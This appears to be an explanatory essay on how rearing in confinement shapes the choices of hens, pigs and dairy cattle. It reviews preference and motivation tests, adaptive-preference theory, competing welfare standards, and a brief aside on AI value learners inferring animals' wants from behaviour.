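# Interpreting the preferences of animals raised in restricted environments

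## Preferences formed in confinement and three ways to treat them

Many animals on farms, in laboratories and in zoos grow up without something their species normally has, such as outdoor ground, litter or companions. This is called restricted rearing. An animal raised this way may refuse the missing thing when people later offer it, and its keepers then have to decide what the refusal means. For example, a farmer might open a pasture gate for a dairy heifer (a young cow that has not yet had a calf) who has lived in a barn all her life. She might walk up to the gate, sniff, and go back to the feed trough, and a week later still spend nearly all her time inside.

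A heifer raised indoors may stay in the barn even when the gate to pasture is open. She may prefer the barn, which has feed, shade and a dry place to lie. She may only be wary of unfamiliar ground, which can pass, or she may not know what pasture is good for. Or life indoors may have given her tastes that she would keep however long she spent outside. Her behaviour at the gate looks the same in all these cases. Rearing fairly clearly affects the choice on average. When Motupalli (2014), in *Factors that influence dairy cow preference to be indoors or at pasture*, gave heifers free access to both places, those reared without pasture spent 82.6% of their time indoors, against 55.6% for those with experience of it. But this difference between groups does not show which explanation fits a particular heifer.

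Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it was formed or changed in response to a restricted set of options, as when confinement shapes what an animal wants. An example is the fable of the hungry fox that cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who asked in *Sour Grapes* (2016 edition) why anyone should judge a distribution of goods by people's wants if those wants have already adjusted to what people can get.

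Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes and then talked himself out of them, the heifer never wanted pasture, so confinement would have formed her preference rather than changed it. Elster's term covers both cases, as does the definition in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, where Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Calling the heifer's preference adaptive describes its origin but leaves open whether anyone should discount it.

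### How preference tests and motivation tests work

A preference test is an experiment that records which of two or more options an animal chooses or spends time with. The idea entered farm animal welfare in 1965, when the ethologist W. H. Thorpe, a member of a British parliamentary committee, suggested that scientists might "ask" animals about their surroundings. The committee had criticised fine chicken wire as a floor for caged hens because their feet could not grip it well. According to Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, Hughes and Black ran the first preference test on a farm welfare question in 1973. They put hens in cages with a different floor in each half and recorded how long the birds spent on each. The hens' preferences were weak but, contrary to the committee's criticism, favoured the chicken wire.

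Researchers can measure a preference in several ways, including by which option an animal picks most often and by where it spends most of its time, and these two measures can disagree. In 1977 Marian Dawkins gave hens free access to cages and larger pens for 12 hours, and the hens spent a good deal of that time in the cages. She then used a T-shaped maze in which one turn led to five minutes in a battery cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run, and the hens tended to pick the run. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* describes an experiment in which cows at a choice point midway between barn and pasture headed for the pasture 66.2% of the time, yet spent more of the whole day indoors. The two results are compatible, because a cow may want to go out after milking and still want to spend most of her hours near the feed.

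Preferences also change with circumstances. Fraser and Matthews report that pigs are strongly attracted to straw when foraging but hardly care about it when drinking. They seek it out for resting in a cool room and avoid it in a warm one, and sows want it much more just before they give birth. Because a short test at one time of day can easily mislead, researchers moved from brief maze trials to recording animals over days or weeks.

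Even a well-run preference test only ranks the options offered, for those animals in those conditions. It is a poor measure of how much the difference matters to them, because a preference for grapes over cherries and a preference for a house over a dungeon would both be recorded as a choice.

A motivation test measures how strongly an animal wants something by how much effort it will spend to reach it, such as pushing a weighted door. To compare cows' motivation for pasture and for feed, von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017), in *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, trained 22 dairy cows to push open a gate that led to fresh feed after milking. The gate began at 7 kg, and the researchers added 7 kg each day until the cows stopped pushing. They then repeated the procedure with the gate leading to pasture, while fresh feed was freely available in the barn.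 The heaviest weight a cow would push averaged about 37 kg for feed and 31 kg for pasture. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few cows this is weaker evidence of equal motivation than the paper's title suggests, and the average for pasture was lower. Still, the cows' willingness to push that much weight to leave a barn with fresh feed shows more than a slight interest in going out.

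Researchers can also increase the work required for a reward step by step and measure what economists call elasticity of demand. Demand is inelastic if the animal works harder to keep getting the same amount, and elastic if it settles for less. In a 1994 experiment, Matthews and Ladewig made pigs press a plate with their noses and raised the number of presses required for each reward. As the requirement for food rose from 1 press to 30, the pigs pressed more and kept their intake fairly constant. When the reward was contact with another pig, they did not press enough to keep the amount constant. On this measure, food mattered more to them than company, at least under those conditions.

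Both tests are hard to interpret when the animal is inexperienced, meaning it has never had the option being tested. How hard an animal pushes on a gate depends on what it expects to find behind it, and the heifer has almost nothing to base an expectation on. Von Keyserlingk and colleagues kept all their cows on the test pasture for five days before testing. Without those five days, cows that had never grazed might have pushed only a low weight either because they had little interest in pasture or because they didn't know what was behind the gate.

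Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, argues that motivation tests are likely to undervalue the step from having no choice to having some, because an animal must learn, choose and work merely to take part. If Franks is right, the heifer might value an open gate even if she seldom walks through it, and neither test would detect that.

### Value learners and reward inference

A value learner is an AI system that infers what others want or need from evidence and then acts on it. Such a system might run a dairy barn, tracking the cows by camera and deciding when to open gates, where to put feed and whether the farm needs a pasture. One way to build a value learner is reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent wants more.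 The method requires a set of candidate reward functions and an assumption about how wants lead to actions, commonly that the agent picks better options more often than worse ones. It works out what behaviour each candidate would produce and favours the candidates that come closest to what the agent did.

In the simplest version, if a heifer spends eight of every ten hours indoors, the system will infer a reward function that values the barn well above the pasture. If the designers assume she knows what the pasture offers, the system will attribute her staying indoors to preference. But the same movements would also fit a heifer that would love to graze and believes there is nothing outside for her. More weeks of the same footage would not distinguish between these explanations.

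### Three standards for what counts

Even if an observer, human or machine, learned everything it could from watching the gate, deciding what to do for the heifer would still require a standard for what is good for her.

On the as-given standard, an animal's present choices settle what is good for it. Several farmers in *Canadian dairy farmer views about animal welfare* reason this way, holding that the cow "knows best" and should be free to go in and out as she likes. Another used similar reasoning to justify keeping his herd inside, saying that nine in ten of his cows would be back within half an hour, wanting their feed and beds. Part of the standard's appeal is that people can guess wrongly about what animals want, as the hens on chicken wire show. The National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011) argues that individuals are generally in the best position to know what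 they want, but warns that confinement can distort preferences. Under the as-given standard, the farmer should let the heifer stay in. He can leave the gate open if it costs him nothing, but her choice gives him no reason to fence a field.

One worry is that an owner could make almost any housing acceptable by keeping animals in it from a young enough age. Elster raises a similar objection to utilitarianism, the theory that it is right to satisfy people's desires. If preferences adapt without limit, any action will satisfy them, so the theory cannot be used to decide what to do.

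The informed-preference standard replaces the animal's present choice with the one it would make after adequate experience of the options. To apply it to a heifer raised in a barn, the farmer first takes her outside for some days or weeks in reasonable weather, with feed and shelter within reach. This planned experience is called exposure. He then opens the gate and follows her choice, even if she still heads for the barn.

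This idea is as old as preference testing. Thorpe's example was African buffalo that had been captured in Kenya, held in pens and then released into Nairobi National Park. Toward nightfall they came back and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of the park director's office. Thorpe concluded that it was legitimate to "ask" these buffalo what they preferred because they had lived in a range of conditions. They had experience of the wild, but that park was new to them and smelled of lion, and Thorpe guessed that its unfamiliarity put them off.

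The amount of experience needed varies a lot. Dawkins found that caged hens were at first reluctant to choose an outdoor run, but that a few minutes in it were enough to overcome this. Sows studied by Phillips and colleagues began with a strong preference for the concrete they knew and took several weeks to lose it. A farmer who gives the heifer an afternoon outside may therefore not have given her adequate experience.

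The species-typical standard is based on what members of a species need to live well, regardless of what the individual animal chooses. In *Animal Capabilities and Freedom in the City*, the philosopher Delon works within Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, on which justice requires that each creature have real opportunities to live well as the kind of creature it is. He uses species norms as the main benchmark, after some evaluation of which ones deserve weight. Cattle are grazing animals, so the standard calls for giving the heifer pasture, helping her learn to use it, and continuing to provide it even if she stays reluctant. It does not have to mean shutting her out in the rain. Deciding which natural behaviours matter is difficult. The review *Welfare of dairy cows* holds that welfare improves especially when animals can perform natural behaviours that they value, but choosing behaviours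 by that rule makes the standard depend partly on the animal's own motivation.

If the heifer becomes a keen grazer after exposure to pasture, all three standards support giving her pasture. But a few weeks earlier the as-given standard supported keeping her in the barn, and it provides no reason to trust her later choice over her earlier one. If she still prefers the barn after a fair trial of pasture, only the species-typical standard supports keeping the field.

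### What the animal wants and what should count

What the heifer wants and what should count in deciding how she lives are separate questions, but they are easily confused. Experiments can show what she wants now and what she would want after exposure to pasture, but no test with a weighted gate can show whether those wants should decide how she lives. The farmer who kept his herd inside went from a guess about what his cows would do to a conclusion about what he needed to provide. Someone who is sure that cows belong on grass can just as easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss every refusal as fear.

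Animals sometimes want things that are bad for them. Fraser and Matthews give the example of trap-nests, nest boxes that a hen cannot leave until a handler releases her, sometimes hours later and without food or water. Hens keep using them, which shows how much a hen wants a nest when she lays, but very little about how she feels during the confinement that follows. The heifer's choice is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because some effects of housing appear late. Earlier research that Motupalli reviews links pasture access to less lameness and less mastitis, an infection of the udder, but a heifer choosing at a gate cannot take into account whether she will be lame next year.

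An animal's preferences can also mislead when it fails to want something a healthy animal would want. Franks and her colleagues found that rats differ in how much they do to keep their surroundings dark, which for a rat means safe. A keeper could assume the less motivated rats simply have different tastes and house them accordingly, or treat their lack of interest as a sign of poor welfare and try to raise it. Data on motivation alone may not show which is right.

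It makes sense to start with the questions an experiment can settle. The first is whether rearing has affected the choice at all, which can be tested by comparing inexperienced animals with experienced ones of the same kind. If it has not, there is much less to argue about. If it has, the next step is to give the inexperienced animals experience of what they lacked and test them again. Some wants may need no experience, and these deserve a separate search because the animal cannot have learned them from the thing it lacked. For example, a hen that has never had litter may go through the motions of dustbathing on bare wire. The choice between the standards should come after these tests, which may have narrowed the cases in which the standards conflict. Building the chosen standard into a value learner comes last. A designer who skips the choice still ends up with a standard, and with plain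 reward inference it will be something close to the as-given one.

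## How to tell whether an animal's rearing has shaped its choice

To find out whether rearing has affected a choice, a researcher can offer the same choice, under the same conditions, to two groups of animals with different pasts. If hens that have lived outdoors walk out through an open door while hens from cages stay in, and the groups are otherwise alike, their different pasts are the likely cause. If both groups stay in, something other than rearing is probably keeping them there.

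Groups with different histories often differ in other ways too, particularly when the animals have sorted themselves. Grigor (1993), in *Use of Space by Laying Hens*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, watched a free-range flock of about 600 hens, of which an average of 15% were outdoors. He picked 16 hens that were outside in more than half of his counts and 16 that he never saw outside, then tested how fearful they were. Chickens often go limp when held on their backs for a few seconds, a reaction called tonic immobility, and more fearful birds stay limp for longer. The outdoor hens stayed limp for a median of 57 seconds and the indoor hens for 160 seconds. Because the hens chose whether to go out, we can't tell from this comparison whether time outdoors made them less fearful or less fearful hens were more likely to go out.

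Randomly assigning animals to different rearing conditions can show whether rearing has shaped their choices. Grigor divided 56 hens at random into three groups when they were 12 weeks old. Over the next eight weeks, he caught one group 30 times and carried the birds in a crate to a grass paddock, where they spent 25 hours in all. He caught and crated the second group as often but released it into an empty indoor pen, because being caught and carried might change how a hen behaves. The third group stayed at home. He then put hens in a covered box in the corner of the paddock, opened the door and timed how long they took to come out, for up to an hour.

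The hens that knew the paddock came out of the box after 38 seconds on average. Those that had only been handled took 1,909 seconds (about 32 minutes), and those that had stayed at home took 2,785 seconds (about 46 minutes). The handled hens came out somewhat sooner than the untouched ones but took about as long to get two metres from the box. Grigor tested the hens in groups of four, and hens tend to follow one another, so their times are not fully independent. This is unlikely to explain such a large gap, though.

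It is less clear what the 25 hours outdoors changed. Grigor concluded that they had lowered the hens' general fearfulness. The exposed hens did come out of tonic immobility sooner than the hens that had stayed at home (a median of 96 seconds against 224.5), but the handled hens, at 206 seconds, did not differ significantly from either group. The evidence is stronger that the exposed hens were no longer afraid of that particular paddock, and Grigor did not test them in a different one.

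### Cages, runs and floors

Marian Dawkins's experiments suggest that an animal's history can strongly affect its response to one option and barely affect its response to another. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Dawkins was surprised to find that hens showed no preference between a battery cage and a larger pen. She thought the two might not have seemed different enough to the hens, since both were indoors and the pen's main advantages were its size and the wood shavings on its floor.

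The outdoor run was a bigger change, and prior experience had a strong effect on whether hens chose it. Dawkins reported that hens that had been living outside chose the run consistently and by a wide margin, whereas the caged hens were reluctant at first. Anyone who tested only the caged hens, and only once, could have mistaken that reluctance for a lasting preference.

Rearing made less difference to hens' choice of flooring. Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, found that hens preferred large cages to small ones and grass floors to wire, and chose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. According to Faunalytics' *Letting Chickens Be Chickens*, a summary written for animal advocates, only 3 of the 16 hens preferred wire to grass, and 2 chose the large wire cage over the small grass one. Hens from battery cages and hens kept outdoors did not differ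 significantly in what they chose, but the outdoor hens chose much faster.

The lack of a significant difference in floor choice is weak evidence that rearing has no effect on it, because with 16 hens split between two histories, only a large difference would have reached significance. Faunalytics suggests that the difference in speed shows better mental well-being in outdoor hens, but familiarity seems a simpler explanation, because they already knew grass. A researcher who recorded only the final choices would have missed this effect of rearing.

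Studies disagree even on whether hens value litter more than space. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, reported that to reach litter, hens entered cages so small they could hardly turn round. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, agreed that hens prefer litter to wire, but in their motivation test hens gave litter a low priority compared with more space. The difference may come from the method, the cage sizes offered or the birds' histories. Weeks (2006) pointed out in a review of the evidence that rearing also complicates attempts to measure how much hens value dustbathing.

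There are clearer signs that earlier experience affects how hens choose nests and perches. Wood-Gush and Murphy found in 1970 that hens, which are generally thought to like laying in the dark, preferred dark nests only if they had used them before. Colson (2008) cites further work in which earlier experience affected how adult hens used perches and nest boxes and whether they preferred extra space in the litter area. Researchers should therefore test the effect of rearing separately for each choice, because a finding that cage rearing barely affects the choice between grass and wire doesn't show whether it affects the choice between a barn and a field.

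### When rearing affects the response to anything new

In all of these comparisons, only one group had encountered the option before. Rearing can also change how an animal responds to anything new, which can look like a lack of interest in one particular thing.

Skånberg, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Making the most of life*, tested this with 364 laying-hen chicks in 16 pens. Every pen had the same amount of litter and perch space. Half the pens had one type of litter and one type of perch, and the others had four types of each: sand, wood shavings, straw and peat for litter, and rubber, plank, rope and mesh for perches. After four weeks the researchers swapped the conditions in half the pens, so some chicks gained variety and others lost it. At 16 weeks all the birds moved to identical laying pens.

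Birds that had a variety of litter and perches from week 5 to week 15 were better at finding food they had never seen before. In an unfamiliar arena with live mealworms in coffee cups, they ate 41% of the worms, while birds with a single type of litter and perch ate 20%. When the researchers hid mealworms under straw pellets in the home pen, the two groups ate 48% and 33%. In groups that had variety in the first four weeks, the first bird got up onto a perch or nest sooner after the move to the laying pen.

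The team also offered the adult hens six boxes of litter for an hour. On average, about 2% of a pen's birds were foraging at any moment in a type of litter new to them, compared with 4% in their current type and 4.5% in a type they had known as chicks. In pens that had only ever had one type, the first bird took longer to step into a new litter than into the one it knew from rearing. There was no such delay in pens that had gained or kept variety. Birds that had started with four types and then lost three did not fit this pattern as well, because they took longest to enter the litters they had known as chicks. Skånberg and colleagues suggest that losing choices may have discouraged these birds. This is possible, but four pens in each condition is a small sample.

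The paper also reports that birds with any experience of variety spread out faster in their new pen. However, the overall test did not reach significance, and the claim rests on later comparisons between particular time periods. When the hens got access to an outdoor range in their last week, the rearing conditions made no significant difference. Over 12.5 hours on three days, birds from only 9 of the 16 pens went out. These included all four pens that had gained variety, but the numbers are too small to tell whether this was more than chance.

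If barren rearing makes an animal slow to approach anything new, a difference between experienced and inexperienced animals at a pasture gate may have little to do with pasture. A researcher can check by adding something neither group has encountered, such as the hemp shavings in the litter test. If barn-reared heifers are slower than pasture-reared ones to approach an unfamiliar feed or a strange object in the yard, part of their hesitation at the gate is general caution. If they approach these just as quickly, the hesitation is more likely to be about the field.

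### Duncan's criticism

In 1978 the poultry scientist Ian Duncan objected that every measure of preference is relative. A hen that picks a run over a cage may like both places or dislike both, so her choice does not show that she suffers in the cage.

Dawkins had already tried to address part of this problem in 1977 by testing hens' preference for the run against food and the company of other hens. If an animal will give up something that clearly matters to it to reach the run, it must value the run highly. Weighted gates apply the same idea in smaller steps. Neither method gives an absolute measure, but both compare an option with something whose importance is fairly well understood, which in practice answers most of Duncan's concerns.

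Comparing animals with different histories can indicate which rankings depend on experience. It does not answer Duncan's objection, because two groups might rank the cage and the run differently and still dislike both.

A few years later Duncan and another critic, van Rooijen, added that animals do not always choose what is good for them in the long run. In *Mechanisms of decision making and the interpretation of choice tests*, Bateson (2004) explains why captivity makes such poor choices more likely. Choices that would have served an animal well in the wild may serve it badly in a barn, and selective breeding may have weakened its ability to choose well. One reply, which Bateson traces to Nicol, is that an animal's welfare may still be highest when it gets what it wants, as long as its physical health does not suffer badly.

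This reply works better for a choice between two kinds of bedding than for the heifer at the gate. Her choice may affect her health, since research has linked pasture access to less lameness and mastitis. The reply also depends on already knowing what she wants. If she is avoiding the field because it frightens her, following her choice spares her a fright now but may keep her from something she would want after a week outside.

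### Why an inexperienced animal may refuse

Once a comparison shows that rearing affects a choice, the next step is to find out why the inexperienced animals hold back. Five reasons are common enough to check for. Their signs, described below, overlap, and an animal may have more than one reason.

| Reason for refusing | What an observer may see | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the unfamiliar | The animal stops at the entrance, startles or turns back, but goes further on later visits | Repeat the test over several days; add a familiar feeder or calm companions |
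| Missing skills | It approaches and tries, then slips, misjudges the distance or gives up | Make access easier, for example with a ramp or a lower perch, or teach the movement separately |
| No cue that the option exists | It passes by without looking or sniffing | Let it see, smell or briefly sample the option, then offer the choice again |
| Poor welfare that dulls wanting | It also ignores treats that its species usually likes | Offer sugar water; treat any pain or improve the housing, then retest |
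| Indifference | It goes in calmly, looks around and leaves, and experienced animals do the same | After exposure, measure how hard it will work for the option, at different times of day and in different weather |

Fear of the unfamiliar is the easiest to detect because it usually fades. In another of Grigor's experiments, hens from indoor pens took an average of 2,557 seconds to leave a box for an unfamiliar paddock on the first day and 139 seconds on the fourth. The average then rose to between 300 and 489 seconds over the next four days, so hens that had lost most of their fear still did not leave quickly.

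Hens also came out of the box sooner when something familiar, the only feeder, stood outside it, even though they had free access to food at home and were not hungry. But they did not go much further than the feeder. Grigor also found that hens were more willing to leave the box when other hens were already in the paddock, whether or not they knew them, and most willing when there were six. A farmer could use this by putting a few experienced cows in the field before opening the gate to the heifers, although cattle may not respond as hens do.

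Each test gives the animal some experience of the option. By the fourth day, Grigor's hens were no longer inexperienced. A researcher who wants to know how inexperienced animals respond can therefore use only the first trial.

An animal that lacks the skill to reach something can appear not to want it. Hens that grow up without perches have difficulty perching as adults, and hens without perches in their first four weeks later lay more of their eggs on the floor instead of in nests. If the nests are raised, a keeper might think that these hens do not care where they lay, when they never learned to reach the nests. Early variety in perches made birds quicker to use raised structures, and Skånberg and colleagues suggest that these birds may have recognised a strange perch as a perch, had better balance, or had stronger bones and muscles. Adding a ramp or a lower nest would help to show whether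 a hen is physically unable to reach a nest or uninterested in it.

Some animals do not respond to an option because nothing has drawn their attention to it. The hens that ate fewer of the hidden mealworms may not have rejected them, since they may never have found them. An animal's motivation may also be dormant. Grigor describes hens that gradually stopped stretching, wing-flapping and making other comfort movements over four weeks in single cages. The urge may have faded without anything to trigger it, or it may have been building up, since animals that regain the space for such movements sometimes perform them in a burst. If this rebound comes within minutes of the hens being given room, it is hard to argue that they had lost interest.

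Poor welfare can reduce an animal's interest in things it would normally want. Franks points to research in which pigs and horses with poor welfare were not motivated by sugar water, which animals usually find rewarding. A heifer who is lame or in pain may ignore the gate for the same reason, but she will ignore most other things too. If she eats treats eagerly and takes an interest in new objects but still will not go out, a general loss of interest is unlikely to be the cause.

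Indifference is mostly inferred by ruling out the other reasons an animal might not use an option. It is a serious possibility, because an animal may have good reasons to stay where it is. Grigor notes that a free-range house usually contains food, water, litter and nests, which cover most of a hen's needs, while outside there may be bad weather and predators. But in one flock of 1,400 birds, fed twice a day from hoppers in the field and given no food indoors, the hens spent most of the day outside and spread out over the whole area. So a hen may be indifferent to the field as it is but use it heavily if it has something she wants. The best evidence of indifference is that an animal seldom uses an option despite long experience of it, easy access and good health.

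### Which group to believe

When two groups of animals choose differently, the difference alone does not show which group's choices are the better guide to what is good for them. Franks gives the example of rats and opioids. In the 1960s Kumar and colleagues found that rats were highly motivated to get opioids, and someone applying the as-given standard might have concluded that the drugs belonged in a good life for a rat. In 1978 Alexander and colleagues compared rats in different kinds of housing, and Franks reports that the strong desire became an aversion in rats that lived with others in complex surroundings. Later studies did not always reproduce the effect of housing on morphine drinking, so calling it a complete reversal probably overstates it. The rat experiments still illustrate how a barren cage might create a want, whereas the heifer's confinement may have prevented one from forming.

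Most people would trust the choice of the rats in the better housing, but partly because they already believe, for reasons outside the experiments, that opioids are bad for rats. Franks asks how anyone without such independent knowledge should house an animal to discover its normal wants, if those wants depend on its upbringing, present surroundings and welfare. She suspects that there may be no single normal level of wanting.

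Familiarity can bias an animal's choice toward the outdoors as well as toward indoor housing. An animal that has lived only outdoors does not know the barn or the cage, so its choice is not necessarily better informed than that of an animal raised indoors.

In *Gilts prefer an open pen to a stall* (2024), Ede, Ceribelli and Parsons gave 29 gilts, young female pigs that had not yet had a litter, a free choice between an open pen and individual crates for seven days. None had experience of breeding crates. The open pen made up 71% of the floor, so a gilt with no preference would have spent about 71% of her time there, but the median gilt spent 95.2%. Two of the 29 preferred the crates on the first night, and nine did on the last. Ede and colleagues think the gilts may have grown used to the bare pen and become curious about the crates, or may have stopped being wary of the crates once they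 learned they could leave. Most gilts still preferred the pen, but the preference would have looked stronger if the experiment had stopped after the first night.

Ede and colleagues also put feed and water on both sides. In an earlier study, sows spent less than 20% of their time in the open area on average, and the team thinks this was mainly because food and water were available only in the stalls. A test of rearing needs the same precaution. If the only feed is in the barn, heifers may stay close to it however they were reared, which could hide an effect of rearing. Weather, shade and the time of day can distort a comparison in much the same way, even when both groups have the same conditions, if those conditions push all the animals towards one side.

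Even a carefully balanced test covers only the options people thought to include. A heifer who stays in the barn when the alternative is a bare field might go out if the field had trees or other cattle in it. Adding a third option can change which of the first two an animal prefers. Franks argues that asking animals what they want is necessary but not sufficient, because researchers decide how the animals live beforehand, what is on offer and how to interpret the answer. Selective breeding can also alter what animals want, and comparing animals of one breed that have different histories will not reveal this.

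These problems are a reason to be more exact about what a test found. Franks imagines researchers who drop a plastic cube into a tank of blue crabs and see the crabs avoid it. They could report that blue crabs dislike novelty, or that blue crabs living in small, bare tanks dislike unnatural objects. The second description tells a reader much more about when the result is likely to hold. Similarly, researchers could report that heifers reared indoors and tested for one week with feed only in the barn spent most of their time inside, instead of making the much broader claim that heifers prefer barns.

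## Giving indoor-reared cows experience of pasture and testing them again

The difference in preference between heifers reared with and without pasture might disappear once the indoor-reared animals have experienced pasture, and only retesting them afterwards can show whether it does. Motupalli did something similar at Harper Adams University in England, testing heifers from one batch of calves in two successive summers.

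### Motupalli's two summers of tests

Motupalli began with 46 Holstein-Friesian calves and divided them at random when they were about four months old. Fourteen spent the 2011 grazing season on grass. The other 32 lived in a straw yard and ate concentrate and haylage, which is partly dried, fermented grass. Both groups spent the winter indoors.

In the summer of 2012, when the heifers were about 16 months old and pregnant, Motupalli tested 12 from each background in groups of three. Each group stayed locked in the barn for two days to get used to it. The gates then stayed open for ten days and nights, so the heifers could walk 38 metres along a concrete track to a field of ryegrass and clover. Spare heifers were in the next field and the main herd was in the barn, so the test heifers had other cattle nearby in both places. The test heifers got their haylage and concentrate in the barn.

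Over the ten days, the indoor-reared heifers spent an average of 82.6% of their time indoors and the pasture-reared heifers 55.6%, but the indoor-reared heifers' time outside rose by about 1.6 percentage points a day, from roughly 10% to roughly 25% on Motupalli's fitted line. The pasture-reared heifers showed no trend. If the rise had continued at that rate, the indoor-reared heifers would have reached the other group's average after about three weeks. Such trends seldom stay straight for long, so this estimate only suggests that ten days was too short to find out how much time these heifers would eventually choose to spend outside.

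In those days they were partly learning to graze. A grazing cow gathers grass with her tongue, presses it against the pad in her upper jaw and tears it off with a jerk of the head. Indoor-reared heifers grazed for 3.5% of the time Motupalli watched them, against 18.1% for pasture-reared heifers. The indoor-reared heifers spent about twice as much time sniffing, licking and nosing the grass without biting it off (5.1% against 2.4%), and they grazed more as the four days went on.

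The weather may account for some of this. The summer of 2012 was exceptionally wet in Britain. Of the four days on which Motupalli recorded grazing, the first two had the most rain on average and the least grazing. The indoor-reared heifers also went out more when it was warmer, though that relationship is based on only four points, one for each test period, so it is weak evidence on its own. But drier, warmer days towards the end of a test could increase the use of pasture in a way that looks much like learning.

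After the 2012 tests, Motupalli turned both groups out to pasture for the rest of the season. They came back indoors before calving and were tested again in the summer of 2013, when they were producing milk for the first time. Motupalli also tested a third group, about 26 months old, from the same batch of calves but with no experience of pasture. The cows were again tested in threes and had free choice for ten days, during the 19 hours a day when they were not being milked. Motupalli excluded one cow from each group for health reasons, leaving 11 in each.

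| Experience of pasture before the 2013 test | Time at pasture in 2012 | Time at pasture in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Two grazing seasons | 44.4% | 62.1% |
| Second season only | 17.4% | 68.4% |
| None | Not tested | 2.5% |

The middle row shows the retest. Heifers that had mostly stayed in the barn in 2012 spent over two-thirds of their time outside a year later, after part of a summer on grass. They grazed as soon as they could, even though some had been indoors for up to seven months. At night, the typical cow in both experienced groups was outside about 85% of the time.

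Only part of that change came from the summer on grass. The heifers reared on pasture also went out more in 2013, by about 18 percentage points, so something else about that year probably encouraged both groups to go out. The ground was dry, for example, and cows dislike lying on wet ground. If the same influences accounted for 18 points of the indoor-reared group's 51-point rise, exposure to pasture would explain about 33 points, which is still a large effect. This estimate is rough because the pasture-reared heifers had also gained another summer's experience, and the 12 animals representing each group may not have been the same in both years.

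### Does it matter how old a cow is when she first goes out?

In 2013, the cows that had never been on pasture spent 97.5% of their time indoors. Unlike the previous year's heifers, they did not go out more as the days passed; they were outside most on the first day, about 5% of the time. Motupalli concluded that cows develop a preference for pasture if they first experience it within about two years of weaning, and that cows introduced to it later prefer to stay indoors.

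Research on other grazing animals makes this plausible. In an experiment that Motupalli reviews, goats first given blackbrush, a shrub, at six months old were taking 29 bites a minute after 30 days, compared with 22 for goats that started at 18 months. Sheep accept new foods more readily when young, and heifers seem to learn better than cows that have recently calved. But these studies are mostly about skills and willingness to try new food, and a cow that is slow to learn to graze might still come to like being outside.

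The two tests differed in more than the animals' age. The 26-month-old cows were producing milk, which takes a great deal of feed. They were also fed better in the barn, on a total mixed ration (a complete blend of silage, concentrate and minerals), while the heifers had been given haylage and a bucket of concentrate. Motupalli suggests that the cows went out on the first day because the field was new and returned to the ration when they got hungry, whereas the heifers had time to explore. If so, a cow of the same age that was not producing milk might have behaved like the heifers.

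The amount of experience the animals got during the test also matters. At 2.5% of 19 hours, the inexperienced cows were outside for less than half an hour a day, or under five hours in ten days, while the inexperienced heifers of 2012 were outside for about 42 hours. The cows had access to pasture but used it so little that they gained very little experience of it. The heifers that changed so much by 2013 had also spent weeks living in a field, without the option of staying in the barn. Motupalli never gave the older cows that treatment, so the data are not enough to conclude that cows like them prefer to remain indoors.

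Some evidence suggests that adult cows can adapt. USDA's *Importance Acclimation to Grazing* presents data from experiments by Lopes and colleagues, who moved cattle reared on pasture and cattle reared in confinement onto grass and compared them. According to Motupalli, inexperienced heifers were grazing like experienced ones after a day, and inexperienced cows in milk after three days. These animals had to live on pasture, and some were part Jersey, a breed that adapts well to grazing. So a cow in milk can probably learn to graze within days when grass is her main option, but Lopes and colleagues did not test whether she would then choose it.

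To separate the effect of age from that of milk production, a researcher would need to introduce groups of cows to pasture at 16 months and at 26 months, with some of the older cows in milk and some not. Every group would need to live outside for the same number of weeks before being given the choice.

The small numbers limit the conclusions that can be drawn from Motupalli's tests. Cattle tend to move together, so three heifers in a group do not make three independent decisions, and each background was represented by only four such groups a year. Motupalli analysed the animals as individuals, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The gap between 2.5% and more than 60% is too wide for this to matter much, but it matters more for the heifers' gradual increase, which was only just statistically significant, and for the finding that one season on pasture worked as well as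 two. With 11 cows in a group, the tests could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the second season.

Cows with the same history also differed a lot from each other. Among those with two seasons on grass, three did all their daytime lying outside and two did over 90% of it in the barn. *Foraging preferences of dairy cows grazing on contrasted multispecies swards* (2025) likewise found that individual cows' preferences for which plants to graze differed from the herd average. A farmer who retests a group of heifers should therefore expect one or two to stay indoors whatever the others do, and this does not mean the exposure failed.

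### Two results that seem to conflict

Published figures on cows' use of pasture vary so widely that they could support almost any policy. According to the review *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior*, cows in different studies chose to spend between 8% and 72% of their available time on pasture. The lowest figure comes from *Preference of dairy cows* (Charlton, Rutter and colleagues, 2011), in which cows spent 91.9% of their time indoors. A farmer who houses cows all year could cite that experiment, while a campaigner for grazing could cite the weighted-gate experiment by von Keyserlingk and colleagues, in which cows pushed about as hard for pasture as for fresh feed. Comparing the conditions of the experiments is a good way to start judging between them.

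| | Charlton and colleagues | von Keyserlingk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of time in each place | Heaviest gate a cow would push |
| Rearing | Indoors | Not reported |
| Pasture experience just before the test | About 14 days | 5 days |
| Feed | Mixed ration indoors, grass outside | Mixed ration indoors, grass outside |
| Distance to pasture | 48 m | 12 m |
| Weather | Cows stayed in more on rainy days | Not reported |
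| Time of day | Free choice after both milkings | Tested after both milkings; cows pushed harder in the evening |

The most important difference is the measure. Charlton's cows spent 8.1% of their time at pasture, a little under two hours a day. A cow could want those two hours badly enough to push a heavy gate every evening and still spend over 90% of her time in the barn, so both results could be true of the same animal.

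Charlton and colleagues also recorded where the cows went first. After each milking they brought the cows to a point midway between the barn and the pasture, and the cows turned towards the barn 66.2% of the time. The hours the cows spent in each place also favoured the barn, by a much wider margin. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* seems to give the same first-choice figure as the share of cows heading for the pasture, but the abstract of the original experiment gives it for the barn.

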